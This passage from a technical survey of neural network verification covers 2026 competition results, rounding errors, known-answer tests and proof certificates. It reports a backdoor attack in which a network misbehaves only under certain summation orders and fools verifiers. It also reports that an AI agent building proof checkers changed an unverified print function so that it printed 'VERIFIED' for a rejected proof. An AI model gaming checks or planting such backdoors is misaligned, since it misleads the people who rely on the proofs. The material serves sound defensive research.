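| Benchmark | Parameters | Varying inputs | Decided by α,β-CROWN | Decided by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
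| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 | 110 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 | 119 of 200 |
| Traffic signs, binarised networks | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 36 of 45 | 1 of 45 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 | 70 of 200 |
| Stability of a quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 | 8 of 80 |

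PyRAT proved 15 properties of VGGNet16, which has 138 million parameters, and none of the quadrotor controller, which has 275 parameters. The quadrotor queries cover whole regions of the controller's state space, whereas the VGGNet16 queries cover small changes around one image, sometimes to a single pixel, so most of VGGNet16 may behave linearly.

The kind of network also affects the results. The traffic-sign classifiers are binarised, meaning their weights, activations or both can only be 1 or −1. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 queries, but no tool proved any property.

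Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, are also hard to verify. Besides ReLUs, they contain an attention mechanism, which multiplies computed values by each other and applies a softmax in the middle of the network. The vision-transformer benchmark had to use unusually small networks, with two or three layers and three attention heads, and replace one standard component with a simpler one. The networks classify only about 60 percent of unchanged images correctly. Each query allows every colour value to change by at most 1/255, yet α,β-CROWN still left 77 of the 200 queries undecided.

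The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances of the transformer benchmark. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all images with known counterexamples, so the competition was unlikely to expose a wrong proof. No other tool decided more than 123 instances, and on the CIFAR-100 classifiers ACT proved 35 properties while α,β-CROWN proved 127. ACT's transformer result therefore needs independent confirmation.

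Language models have billions of parameters, and none of the benchmarks involves verifying one. The closest is safeNLP, which concerns questions that a chatbot should recognise, such as whether the user is talking to a machine. A language model turns each sentence and its rephrasings into lists of 30 numbers, and the designers draw a box around them. The verifier checks whether a small classifier gives the same label to every point in the box. The classifier did so for 418 of the 1,080 boxes and failed to for the other 662. These results apply to the classifier but not to the language model that produces the numbers. A new rephrasing may fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

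Some queries take very long even on networks of a suitable size and kind. On the six image classifiers that Kaulen trained for provable robustness, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 queries undecided after 1,000 seconds each. These 5 percent of queries alone used almost 35 days of computing time. Kaulen selected 60 of the 60,000 queries for the competition, including 18 that had timed out. With an average limit of six minutes per query, α,β-CROWN decided 38, Vibecheck 33 and NeuralSAT 20. SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples, as many as the two leaders, but produced no proofs.

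Some developers accept a weaker guarantee when a proof is infeasible. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) extends an established verifier to video, three-dimensional scans and networks that process graphs, and adds a probabilistic mode for problems that exact reasoning cannot handle. This mode uses conformal inference, a statistical method that runs the system on sample inputs and computes a range that a new output will fall within with a chosen probability. The amount of computation does not depend on the number of unstable ReLUs. But the guarantee allows rare exceptions, and these could easily include a violation like the one in the spike function, which affects one input in a million.

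## Wrong verdicts and computer arithmetic, 2020 to 2026

Computers round the result of almost every operation on real numbers, and this can make a verdict wrong even when the method behind it is sound. The 32-bit floating-point format, the usual choice for neural networks, keeps 24 significant binary digits. It can store every whole number up to 2^24, or 16,777,216, but the next number it can store is 16,777,218. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives a result halfway between the two, and the standard rule rounds it back down. The sum

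16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216

therefore comes out as 0 if the computer works from left to right, and as 1 if it does the subtraction first. The 64-bit format keeps 53 digits and gives 1 in either order, but the same thing happens there with 2^53.

A property can hold for real numbers but fail for the program that runs. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) give the example of SoftSign, a replacement for the sigmoid that takes less computation. It computes x/(|x| + 1). Over the real numbers, a larger x never gives a smaller result. In 32-bit arithmetic, x = 15 gives 0.9375, but a slightly larger input, about 15.00000286, gives about 0.93749994. When 1 is added to the second input, the denominator rounds up far enough to make the quotient fall.

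The drop is less than a ten-millionth, so it matters only to a property with almost no margin. This leaves open whether such errors can grow large enough to overturn a verdict that looks safe.

### Rounding in the verifier and in the network

Rounding can invalidate a proof in two ways. The verifier may compute a bound that is slightly too low and so discard a case that contains a violation. Or the bound may be correct for the exact function f, but the deployed program computes a slightly different function.

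Kai Jia and Martin Rinard (2020) and Dániel Zombori and others (2021) showed that complete verifiers could certify networks that misbehave. According to *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025), Zombori's group exploited numerical errors in the integer-programming solver inside the verifier. Jia and Rinard's attack worked only if the verifier and the deployed network computed with different precision.

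The usual defence is to round outwards (lower limits down, upper limits up), so that the exact output of f always lies between the limits. Szász and colleagues argue that neither this nor exact arithmetic in the verifier would protect the deployed network. Each unit of a network adds up many products, and when the arithmetic is rounded, the sum depends on the order of the additions. That order varies with the processor, the software library and the number of inputs that the computer handles at once.

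A sum of four numbers in the 64-bit format is enough to show the problem:

1 + 1 + 2^53 − 2^53.

When the sum is computed from left to right, every step is exact and the result is 2. An interval analysis in the same order involves no rounding, so it reports that the result lies between 2 and 2. That is correct for the real sum and for a computer that adds in this order, but wrong for a computer that starts with 2^53, which loses each 1 to rounding and ends with 0.

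Szász and colleagues prove that interval analysis covers the deployed program's result if it follows the same order of operations as the program. If the program may use any order, analysing only one order can miss some results, whichever standard rounding rule applies. Analysing the order that gives the lowest result would provide a valid lower bound, but that order is hard to find. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest does not always give the lowest result, and Szász and colleagues suspect that the search is NP-hard. More precise methods do not help, because DeepPoly and CROWN reduce to interval analysis on a plain sum of constants, and zonotopes have the same weakness.

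### One network, two behaviours

Szász and colleagues turned this argument into an attack. They took a digit classifier that correctly labels 98.11 percent of test images, added a unit that computes a sum of this kind, and connected it so that an unexpected result changes the predicted labels. When the software library PyTorch ran one of these networks on a graphics processor, the accuracy was still 98.11 percent with ten images at a time but fell to 0.11 percent with one image at a time.

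They then tested eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on such networks. A verifier passed if it declared none of the first 100 test images robust, because some computers would misclassify them.

| What triggers the bad behaviour | When interval analysis can detect it | Configurations that failed, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A different precision | only at that precision | 10 |
| A different order, first version | already in the usual order | 0 |
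| A different order, second version | in every order except the usual one | 6 |
| A different order, third version | only if the large number comes first or second | 10 |

The verifiers included DeepPoly, DeepZ and earlier members of the α,β-CROWN family. DeepPoly, DeepZ and two tools built on them passed the second order test. Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, because nothing in those methods guarantees a pass.

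These results matter most to someone who verifies a network from an untrusted supplier, because ordinary training is unlikely to produce a unit that adds 1 to 2^53 and then subtracts 2^53. Szász and colleagues tried eight combinations of hardware, library and batch size, and none triggered the bad behaviour in the third version, although a different machine might.

Manino and colleagues offer rough evidence about networks that nobody has tampered with. They translated competition networks into C programs and reran the known counterexamples. For 2 of the 208 properties with a counterexample, no known counterexample violated the property in the C version. They could not check the more worrying case, in which a property holds for real numbers but fails in the program.

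### Tests with known answers

Verifiers can also be wrong because of ordinary programming mistakes. Both kinds of error are easier to find on queries whose answers the tester already knows. The errors a test can expose depend on how the tester determined those answers.

SoundnessBench, which the α,β-CROWN team proposed for the annual competition, tests verifiers for wrong proofs. Some of its networks contain deliberately planted counterexamples that are hard to find with the usual gradient-based attacks. A verifier that returns unsat on a query with a planted counterexample is wrong. On the 60 queries of the 2026 edition, α,β-CROWN proved 14 properties, found 45 counterexamples and received a penalty on the remaining query. Vibecheck also proved 14 properties, found 39 counterexamples and left seven queries undecided. NeuralSAT found 13 counterexamples and had eight errors.

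The competition's 3-SAT benchmark can expose errors whether a tool wrongly reports that a formula has a solution or wrongly reports that it has none, because half of the formulas have solutions. In 2026, SuperSimple made 14 errors on this benchmark and CORA made one.

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, built 225 queries in which the property always holds, most of them with a short algebraic proof. One type uses pairs of ReLUs such as

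max(0, 0.1 + x) and max(0, 0.1 − x), with x between −1 and 1.

The two arguments add up to 0.2, so the larger ReLU output is always at least 0.1. But each ReLU is unstable, and a relaxation that treats them separately allows both outputs to be 0. Adding more pairs makes the query harder without changing the answer.

α,β-CROWN answered 193 of the 225 correctly, NeuralSAT 188, PyRAT 160, Marabou 122 and nnenum 105. The remainder includes timeouts and types of network that a tool does not support, but several tools also reported violations that do not exist. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these false alarms to numerical tolerances. In one test they computed the smallest change to an input that fools the network and permitted changes up to 99.9 percent of that size. Several verifiers still answered sat.

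Queries of this type cannot expose a wrong proof, since a program that always answered unsat would score perfectly. Troxell and colleagues therefore ran a separate test in which the permitted change was larger than the smallest harmful one. The test showed that a popular verifier mishandled conditions joined by "or" and reported false properties as proved. Most robustness queries contain such conditions, because any of several wrong labels could score highest. The developers have corrected the mistake, which was unrelated to rounding.

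### Errors in the 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues count incorrect results and missing counterexamples for each tool in the regular track. Apart from Agate, whose 955 cases its developer traced to a late bug, the tools with errors were:

| Tool | Errors | Correct verdicts | Where the errors occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 elsewhere |
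| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 | 3-SAT networks |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 | 7 on shifted digit images, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | 559 | an image-generating network |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 | 3-SAT networks |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 | SoundnessBench |

The other five tools, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, had none.

These numbers include both wrong proofs and counterexamples that were missing or failed the check, but only a wrong proof would mislead someone who relies on a guarantee. One fault can also produce many errors. The safeNLP queries all concern two small networks of the same design, so a single bug could account for all 86 of NeuralSAT's errors there.

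A count of zero is weak evidence too, because a wrong proof can go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. The organisers say they will explore scoring against known answers where these exist.

An attack can also hide a fault in the proof method. Most verifiers first run an attack, which searches for a counterexample by following gradients, and start proving only if that fails. A tool can therefore have a perfect record on queries with counterexamples without its proof method ever running on them. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot tested α,β-CROWN on nine of the 3-SAT queries from the 2025 competition, where it had made no mistakes on this benchmark. With attacks switched off and most other settings at their defaults, it answered unsat on two queries that have counterexamples. Its competition setup had also used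 an integer-programming solver, so the attacks may not explain the whole difference.

### When a violation is too small to count

Rounding also makes counterexamples hard to judge. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the query's conditions by a small tolerance, which could change the correct verdict. In the running example, y ≤ 2 holds for every input in the square. At x1 = 1.00001 and x2 = 0, just outside the square, y is 2.00002. If the tolerance allows that input, one tool can correctly prove the property while another receives credit for reporting a violation.

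Since 2026 the input must meet the conditions exactly. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks, and check the output. If the output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool gets full points, but its answer does not count against tools that answered unsat. For a query that asks for y ≥ 2.00005, the point (1, 0) would earn full points because its output of 2 is only 0.00005 too low. A correct proof that no such input exists would also earn full points.

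Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. The reference program also rounds, so whether a borderline counterexample is accepted still depends on how that program runs the network. Fixing the program's version makes the outcome reproducible, which is enough for a competition. An engineer who wants to know whether the counterexample holds on a particular aircraft computer would have to run the input on that computer.

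### JET: interval constraints on a graphics processor

Tsao and Talbot's remedy for rounding inside the verifier comes from constraint solving. Pierre Talbot had earlier helped build constraint solvers on abstract domains, and their new solver, JET, stores an interval for every input, unit and output of the network. It works as follows:

1. Tighten the intervals by propagation, both forwards from the inputs and backwards from the negated property, always rounding outwards. Discard the box if an interval becomes empty.
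2. Run the network on the midpoint of the box. If the output violates the property, answer sat.
3. If the box is narrower than a millionth in every direction, set it aside as undecided. Otherwise halve the widest input range and repeat the procedure on both parts.

JET returns unsat only if it has discarded every box. It needs no 0/1 variables because it treats a ReLU directly as a maximum. The same approach extends to sigmoid and tanh.

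On the nine 3-SAT queries, with attacks switched off in the other tools and five minutes per query, the results were:

| Verifier | Correct | Wrong | Undecided or error |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Marabou | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| JET | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| PyRAT, ordinary processor | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT, graphics processor | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| α,β-CROWN, ordinary processor | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN, graphics processor | 0 | 1 | 8 |

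PyRAT rounds outwards on an ordinary processor, where switching between rounding directions is slow. Its version for graphics processors uses PyTorch, which offers no control over rounding, and both of that version's errors were wrong proofs. JET rounds outwards on graphics processors, which Tsao and Talbot believe no general solver of this kind had done before.

JET made no errors. It correctly found counterexamples for two queries and timed out on the other seven, so the experiment did not test whether its proofs are correct. The reason to trust them is the mathematical argument for outward rounding. JET encloses the exact output of f, so Szász and colleagues' objection about the order of additions also applies to it.

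Tsao and Talbot also compared Gurobi with IBEX, an older interval solver, on a system of equations with sines and cosines. IBEX returns narrow ranges that are guaranteed to contain a solution. For three of the six variables, Gurobi's value fell outside the closest range, with a difference in the fourteenth decimal place. This confirms that Gurobi's solutions are approximate, but an error of that size would rarely change a verdict about a network.

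### Checking the floating-point program itself

A verifier can avoid the gap between f and the deployed program by analysing the program itself. C code fixes the order of operations, unlike the file formats researchers use to exchange networks. General software verifiers such as CBMC and ESBMC can translate C code, including its floating-point operations, into logical formulas for a constraint solver.

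Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 C programs, of which 450 are known to satisfy the property being checked and 462 are known to violate it. The programs range from single mathematical functions to neural networks with 170,000 parameters. For functions of one 32-bit number, the researchers determined the answer by trying all of the roughly four billion possible inputs. Other programs were built to have a known answer. Each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time per program.

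| Verifier | Correct | Wrong | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |

On average, 11 percent of the verdicts were correct, 3 percent were wrong and the rest were inconclusive. More than a fifth of the definite verdicts were therefore wrong, and most of these were false alarms. Only PeSCo declared unsafe programs safe. It did so ten times, always on networks built from logic puzzles.

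Mathematical functions such as the exponential caused many of the false alarms. A C program calls these functions from a library, and the verifier may lack their exact definitions. When Manino and colleagues added the source code of these functions to the programs, the false alarms of CBMC and Pinaka almost disappeared. But CPAChecker and PeSCo then gave more answers, most of them wrong.

The tools could also handle only very small networks. Among the 3-SAT networks, ESBMC solved those with five inputs and a few with eight, 16 of 96 in total. Verifiers that reason about real numbers solved the competition's version with up to 100 inputs. Manino and colleagues all help develop ESBMC, but they did not modify it for the test.

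Test programs with known answers have already improved these tools. ESBMC had a faulty implementation of an unrelated proof technique, which went unnoticed until Manino and colleagues released an earlier version of their test programs. On the current set, ESBMC's wrong verdicts fell from 295 to none in the 2024 version. Progress since then has been uneven. ESBMC gave 231 correct and ten wrong verdicts in 2025, then 114 correct and none wrong in 2026.

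### Leaving room for rounding error

Other researchers bound the rounding error itself and then check that the property has more room to spare than that. For a sum of n numbers, whatever the order of the additions, the error is at most about

(n − 1) · u · (|x1| + |x2| + … + |xn|),

where u is 2^−24 in the 32-bit format and 2^−53 in the 64-bit format. For 1 + 1 + 2^53 − 2^53 this comes to about 6. The computed result must therefore lie between about −4 and 8, a range that contains both 2 and 0. The range is wide, but it holds for every order, which the interval from 2 to 2 did not.

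In the running example, the inputs are between -1 and 1 and the total rounding error is below one millionth. So a proof that y ≤ 2 for real numbers shows that a 32-bit program never outputs more than 2.000001. The program therefore also satisfies y ≤ 2.5. In a deep network, each layer's rounding errors pass through the next layer's weights and can grow, so the property needs a wider margin.

This method suits integer programming because the bound shows how large the margin is, which an unsat result alone does not. But the bound must be reliable, and making it so may require a repair such as Hoen and Gleixner's. Allowing for the network's rounding error is then a separate step.

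Abstract interpretation can include an allowance for rounding error in the analysis, as Astrée does for flight-control software. Astrée's proofs cover the running program as long as the compiler preserves the program's floating-point operations. Network verifiers that round outwards similarly allow for rounding error in their own calculations, but the network file they start from doesn't specify the order of operations. Szász and colleagues suggest that such tools could be sound for a deployed network if the hardware always used one known order and the verifier followed it with the same precision and rounding rule.

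Constraint solving can model the deployed program exactly, bit for bit, so it can decide properties that hold or fail by a very small margin. The results on small networks show that it also requires the most computation of the three methods.

Changing the network's arithmetic would remove some of these difficulties. Adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order, provided no intermediate result exceeds the available range. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point networks as a promising alternative because their rounding error has a known limit. Mistry and colleagues' integer-programming encoding handles these networks.

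## Proofs that a separate program can check

An unsat verdict gives its user nothing to test. Proving the verifier itself correct would guard against wrong proofs, but Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, considers this close to infeasible because a mature verifier is a complex library for several platforms. Developers of SMT solvers had the same problem, and their solvers now write a certificate for each unsat verdict, which a separate checker examines. The checker has to be much simpler than the solver, and there must be strong grounds for believing that its code is correct.

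If the checker is reliable, the verifier can use any method to reach its verdict, including fast rounded arithmetic or guessing, as long as it produces a valid certificate.

### Lists of clauses

A Boolean solver's certificate lists the clauses the solver learned and ends with the empty clause, which has no literals and so can never be true. To check a clause, the checker sets all its literals to false and runs unit propagation. If this leads to a conflict, the clause follows from the earlier ones.

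Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, illustrates this with the four contradictory clauses used earlier: (1) p ∨ q, (2) p ∨ ¬q, (3) ¬p ∨ q and (4) ¬p ∨ ¬q. Two more lines complete the proof:

| Line | Clause | Hint | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | p | 1, 2 | if p is false, clause 1 makes q true and clause 2 fails |
| 6 | empty | 5, 3, 4 | clause 5 makes p true, clause 3 makes q true and clause 4 fails |

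The two main formats, DRAT and LRAT, differ in whether they include hints. A DRAT proof has none, so the checker must search for the clauses that lead to the conflict. An LRAT proof lists those clauses in order, so its checker does no searching and is small enough for people to prove it correct. Proofs can be huge, and Philipp's test collection includes some of up to 4.6 gigabytes.

### Multipliers and trees

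Linear arithmetic needs even less. When both ReLUs in the running example are active, y = 2·x1, so a violation of y ≤ 2.5 requires

2·x1 ≥ 2.5, while the input set requires x1 ≤ 1.

Multiplying the second inequality by 2 gives 2·x1 ≤ 2, which contradicts the first. The certificate consists of two multipliers, 1 for the first inequality and 2 for the second.

Gokavarapu (2025), in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, states the general rule. Write all the constraints as Av ≤ b, where v contains the variables. A Farkas certificate is a list λ of nonnegative multipliers with

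λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0.

The first condition makes the variables cancel, and the second leaves a negative number on the right. Any v that satisfied the constraints would therefore give 0 ≤ λᵀb < 0, which is impossible. In the example, the constraints are −2·x1 ≤ −2.5 and x1 ≤ 1, and their weighted sum is 0 ≤ −0.5. For a dual bound, the weights must instead satisfy λᵀA = gᵀ and λᵀb ≤ β, which give gᵀv ≤ β. The checker does so little arithmetic that it can easily use exact fractions.

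A query with several cases needs a tree of these certificates. One for the running example has three leaves:

| Leaf | A violation requires | Limits to combine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| first ReLU inactive | (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 ≥ 2.5 | ½ of x1 ≤ 1 and ½ of −x2 ≤ 1 | 2 ≥ 2.5 |
| first active, second inactive | x1 + x2 ≥ 2.5 | x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1 | 2 ≥ 2.5 |
| both active | 2·x1 ≥ 2.5 | twice x1 ≤ 1 | 2 ≥ 2.5 |

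The checker must also confirm that the leaves cover every case. The first leaf uses the upper line of the second ReLU, so the certificate must include a proof that x1 − x2 lies between −2 and 2.

Integer programming adds rounding. VIPR, a certificate format for mixed-integer programs that the solver SCIP can write, lists derived inequalities one after another. Each is a weighted sum of earlier ones, a rounded version of one, or a conclusion that holds on both sides of a split. Suppose a, b and c are 0/1 variables, and no two of them may be 1 together:

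a + b ≤ 1, b + c ≤ 1, a + c ≤ 1.

Suppose a, b and c are integers with a + b ≤ 1, b + c ≤ 1 and a + c ≤ 1. Adding the three inequalities and halving gives a + b + c ≤ 1.5, which rounds down to a + b + c ≤ 1 because the sum is an integer. Adding multiples of the inequalities cannot prove this without rounding, because a = b = c = ½ satisfies all three. Pseudo-Boolean proof formats, such as VeriPB, use this kind of rounding for problems in which every variable is 0 or 1, and they can also certify that a solution is optimal.

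### Enclosures, checked afterwards or proved in advance

In abstract interpretation, the certificate for a loop is its invariant. A checker can repeat the analyser's proof by induction without repeating the widening used to find the invariant.

For a network, the certificate is the enclosure, which consists of the limits for each unit and the lines that bound each ReLU. *TorchLean* (2026) describes a Lean checker for such enclosures. Every slope that α-CROWN tries is sound, so the checker can skip the search for good slopes and test only its result. It then compares the lower limit of the correct label's score with the upper limits of the other labels' scores.

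The multipliers β that α,β-CROWN uses for splits would also fit this scheme. A checker can confirm the resulting bound with one substitution, however long the verifier took to find good values. But each case needs its own check, so a search that ends with a million cases would need a million checks.

The alternative is to have a program, instead of a person, prove the bounding rules correct before they are used. *ConstraintFlow* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2024) presents a small language for such rules, in which all of DeepPoly takes 13 lines instead of thousands. The user declares what a unit's limits and lines mean and how each operation computes new ones. A program then turns each rule into a query for the SMT solver z3.

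For the upper line of an unstable ReLU, the query amounts to whether there are numbers with l < 0 < u, l ≤ z ≤ u and

max(0, z) > u·(z − l)/(u − l).

If z3 returns unsat, the rule is sound for every range. If a programmer had written u·z/(u − l) by mistake, z3 could return the counterexample l = −2, u = 2 and z = 2, where the ReLU outputs 2 but the line gives an upper bound of only 1.

Backward substitution is harder to check because the number of steps depends on the network. The user supplies an invariant, and z3 confirms that it holds at the start and that one more substitution preserves it. Some other queries grow with the network. For example, the query for the maximum of several inputs has a separate set of variables for each input. The proofs therefore cover networks of any shape, but only up to a chosen size. Singh and colleagues report that checking a state-of-the-art analysis takes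 a few minutes. Because the rules are about real numbers, the proofs don't cover rounding in the program that applies them.

### Marabou's proof trees

In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), Isac, Barrett and colleagues added certificates to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. They knew of no earlier network verifier that could prove its unsat verdicts. Each certificate is a tree of ReLU splits with Farkas multipliers at each leaf.

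Most of the difficulty came from the limits that Marabou tightens during the search. A run can tighten thousands of them, and storing a proof for each would use too much memory. For each variable, Marabou instead keeps one list of multipliers for the current lower limit and one for the current upper limit. When a limit changes, Marabou updates that limit's list so that the multipliers derive the new limit directly from the original limits and the splits.

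Some deductions use the definition of a ReLU as well as sums of equations. Marabou records these as lemmas, each with the rule used to derive it, and the checker accepts only rules from a fixed list. With suitable rules, the running example would need no splits. Two lemmas would record the backward reasoning that shows both ReLUs are active, and the multipliers 1 and 2 would complete the proof.

Isac and colleagues tested this on 180 queries about the ACAS Xu networks, and Marabou answered unsat on 113 of them. Their checker examined over 1.46 million leaves and rejected 77, from 16 queries. They gave the rejected leaves to cvc5, an SMT solver, which proved each one in under 20 seconds. Marabou's answers had been right, but some of its multipliers were wrong, probably because of rounding. This suggests using a fast verifier for most of the search and an exact solver to prove the few leaves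 that the checker rejects.

Writing the proofs added 5.7 percent to the running time on average. That figure doesn't include the time lost because Isac and colleagues had to switch off the parts of Marabou that could not yet write proofs. Marabou also simplified each query before it began recording the proof, so an error at that stage could go unnoticed.

The first checker was an ordinary C++ program that used floating-point numbers, so users had to trust it just as they had trusted the verifier. Komendantskaya describes how Desmartin and others rewrote it in Imandra, a theorem prover that can both run programs and prove theorems about them. The new version computes with exact numbers. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) explains that the checker uses proved theorems to certify the multipliers and checks the tree's structure recursively. Komendantskaya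 calls it the first certified proof checker for neural network verification.

### Making the proofs smaller

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the size of a Marabou proof depends mainly on the number of splits. A method that guaranteed short proofs for every unsat query would show that NP = coNP, and whether the two are equal is a major open problem.

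Many proofs are still longer than they need to be. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to remove unnecessary lemmas. One starts from the multipliers at a leaf, finds every lemma they depend on, directly or indirectly, and deletes the rest.

The second way uses the fact that many contradictions have room to spare. Suppose a leaf combines 2·x1 ≥ 2.5 with a learned limit, x1 ≤ 0.9. The original limit, x1 ≤ 1, also gives a contradiction, so the leaf doesn't need the lemma. One version of the method drops as many lemmas as possible from each list of multipliers separately. Another first tries to drop the lemmas that depend on many others. The table shows averages for the second version, with proof size measured as the number of leaves and lemmas:

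| Benchmark | Proof size | Time to check | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 53,145 | 66 s → 8 s | 266 s → 288 s |
| Digit classifier | 49,202 → 11,550 | 1,633 s → 365 s | 1,278 s → 1,406 s |
| Control certificates | 163,592 → 51,493 | 14 s → 3 s | 87 s → 105 s |
| safeNLP | 55,067 → 10,063 | 5.9 s → 1.0 s | 15 s → 16 s |

Across all six benchmarks, the proofs became 37 to 82 percent smaller. For the digit classifier, checking the original proofs took longer than finding them.

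Smaller proofs also let Marabou decide more queries. With 16 gigabytes of memory and five hours per query, the original version decided 123 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries and ran out of memory on the other 57. The version with only the first kind of deletion never ran out of memory and decided 151. The more aggressive versions decided slightly fewer than that.

Producing proofs still slows verification considerably and limits the size of the networks that can be verified. Without producing certificates, the best tools in the 2026 competition decided every ACAS Xu query in less than two minutes. They used graphics processors, while Isac and colleagues used a single ordinary processor, but hardware is not the only difference. The largest network in the proof experiments has 1,750 ReLUs, and the experiments included every competition benchmark that the proof-producing version of Marabou could reasonably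 handle.

Other developers are working on proofs. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023), which introduced NeuralSAT, discussed verifiers' ability to generate proofs. Clause-learning search is well suited to producing certificates because it can record its Boolean steps as clauses and justify each arithmetic conflict with multipliers. By 2026 the NeuralSAT team had published a paper on generating and checking proofs. Ladner and colleagues cite it and two other papers as signs of growing research on the subject. The competition does not yet require proofs, so developers gain no points by providing them.

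### Checkers written by AI agents

Writing a checker and proving it correct has traditionally taken experts a long time. Philipp, of the German company secunet, had AI agents do it, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The agents produced about 45,000 lines of theory and proofs in the proof assistant Isabelle and 87,000 lines of Rust. A person reviewed only the specifications, about 5,000 lines that define what it means for a checker to be correct.

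Most certificate formats have two checkers. Isabelle generates a slow one from a definition it has proved sound. The fast one is a Rust program that the agents proved correct with Verus, a program verifier. The fast checker for LRAT proofs matched the speed of the fastest unverified one on a single processor core.

Verus relies on z3, one of the solvers Philipp did not want to trust, so the agents modified z3 to write a certificate whenever it returns unsat. The checkers certified all 3,726 queries that Verus sent to z3 for 20 Rust packages. This took about as long as Verus took to verify the packages. Three of the packages were the checkers themselves and the other 17 were small examples by Philipp, so the result is little evidence of how well the method would cover other people's programs.

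Philipp also compared existing tools with the new checkers and other independent tests. This revealed errors in widely used programs, some of which exist to catch errors:

| Program | Input, which has a solution | What the program did |
|---|---|---|
| drat-trim, a proof checker | the clauses x8 and ¬x10, with 10 written as 010 | read 010 as 8 in base eight and accepted a proof of unsat |
| lrat-check, distributed with drat-trim | x1 ∨ x2 and ¬x1 ∨ x2 | accepted the empty clause with no hints |
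| z3 | a subset B of {0, 1, 2, 3} that contains 0, with four elements in B ∪ B | answered unsat, although B = {0, 1, 2, 3} works |
| clasp, a solver for logic programs | a program with two solutions | answered that none exists |

In another case, clasp reported a suboptimal solution as optimal. Its developers fixed both errors within three days of Philipp's report, and the z3 team fixed two of the three errors he sent them. None of the solver errors affected the certified queries.

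A proof can also be valid but refute the wrong query. Sundance, a new SMT solver, ignores the commands that open and close a temporary scope. Given a script that assumes x = 1, withdraws the assumption and then assumes x = 2, Sundance returned unsat and wrote a valid proof that x cannot be both 1 and 2. Philipp's verified checker accepted the proof. A checker must therefore read the original query itself and confirm that the certificate refutes that query, not a different version supplied by the solver.

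Philipp then planted defects to see whether the system would catch them. The checkers rejected every false LRAT certificate, but the safeguards around them had six gaps. In one, an agent had changed the function that prints the result, which the proof did not cover, and with a certain setting on, the program printed "VERIFIED" for a proof it had rejected. Philipp closed the gaps, but the safeguards still run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent that tried to disable them might succeed.

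These checkers accept only the kinds of query that Verus produces, so they cannot yet check network proofs. But they already handle clauses and Farkas multipliers, the two main parts of such proofs. If agents can write verified checkers this cheaply, cost is no longer a strong reason for a network verifier to lack one.

### What remains trusted

Certificates remove the need to trust the solver, but users must still trust other things. Philipp's list includes the core of Isabelle, the compilers, several programs that read input files, and the part of Verus that interprets Rust code. Philipp knows of three bugs in that last part that let Verus accept false statements, but the checkers do not use the features involved.

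To trust a proof about a neural network, one must first trust the verifier's interpretation of its input files. Most verifiers read networks in the ONNX format, which has no formal definition. Cordeiro and colleagues quote its entire description of the convolution operator, which "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". If a verifier and the deployed software interpret an operator differently, a valid certificate may describe a different network from the one in use. The property file format had the same weakness until 2026, when VNN-LIB 2.0 introduced a formal grammar and strict types.

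The property must also match the system around the network. In Komendantskaya's example, a network controls the brakes of a car that follows another. If B is a fixed braking strength and v the relative speed, the network must brake with at least strength B whenever the gap is larger than v²/(2B). A separate proof about the cars' motion shows that they then never collide. But the network receives the gap and speed rescaled to numbers between −1 and 1, so somebody has to translate the property into those units. If the translation is wrong, the verifier can still prove the translated property and the checker will accept that proof, but the proof about the cars no longer applies.

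## Checking or constraining each output of systems too large to verify

No verifier can yet prove properties of a whole language model, but a program can often check a single answer. It only has to determine whether P holds for the output y0 that the system produced for the input x0, not for the outputs on all permitted inputs. Since x0 and y0 are known, the program can evaluate P on them directly and needs no information about how y0 was produced.

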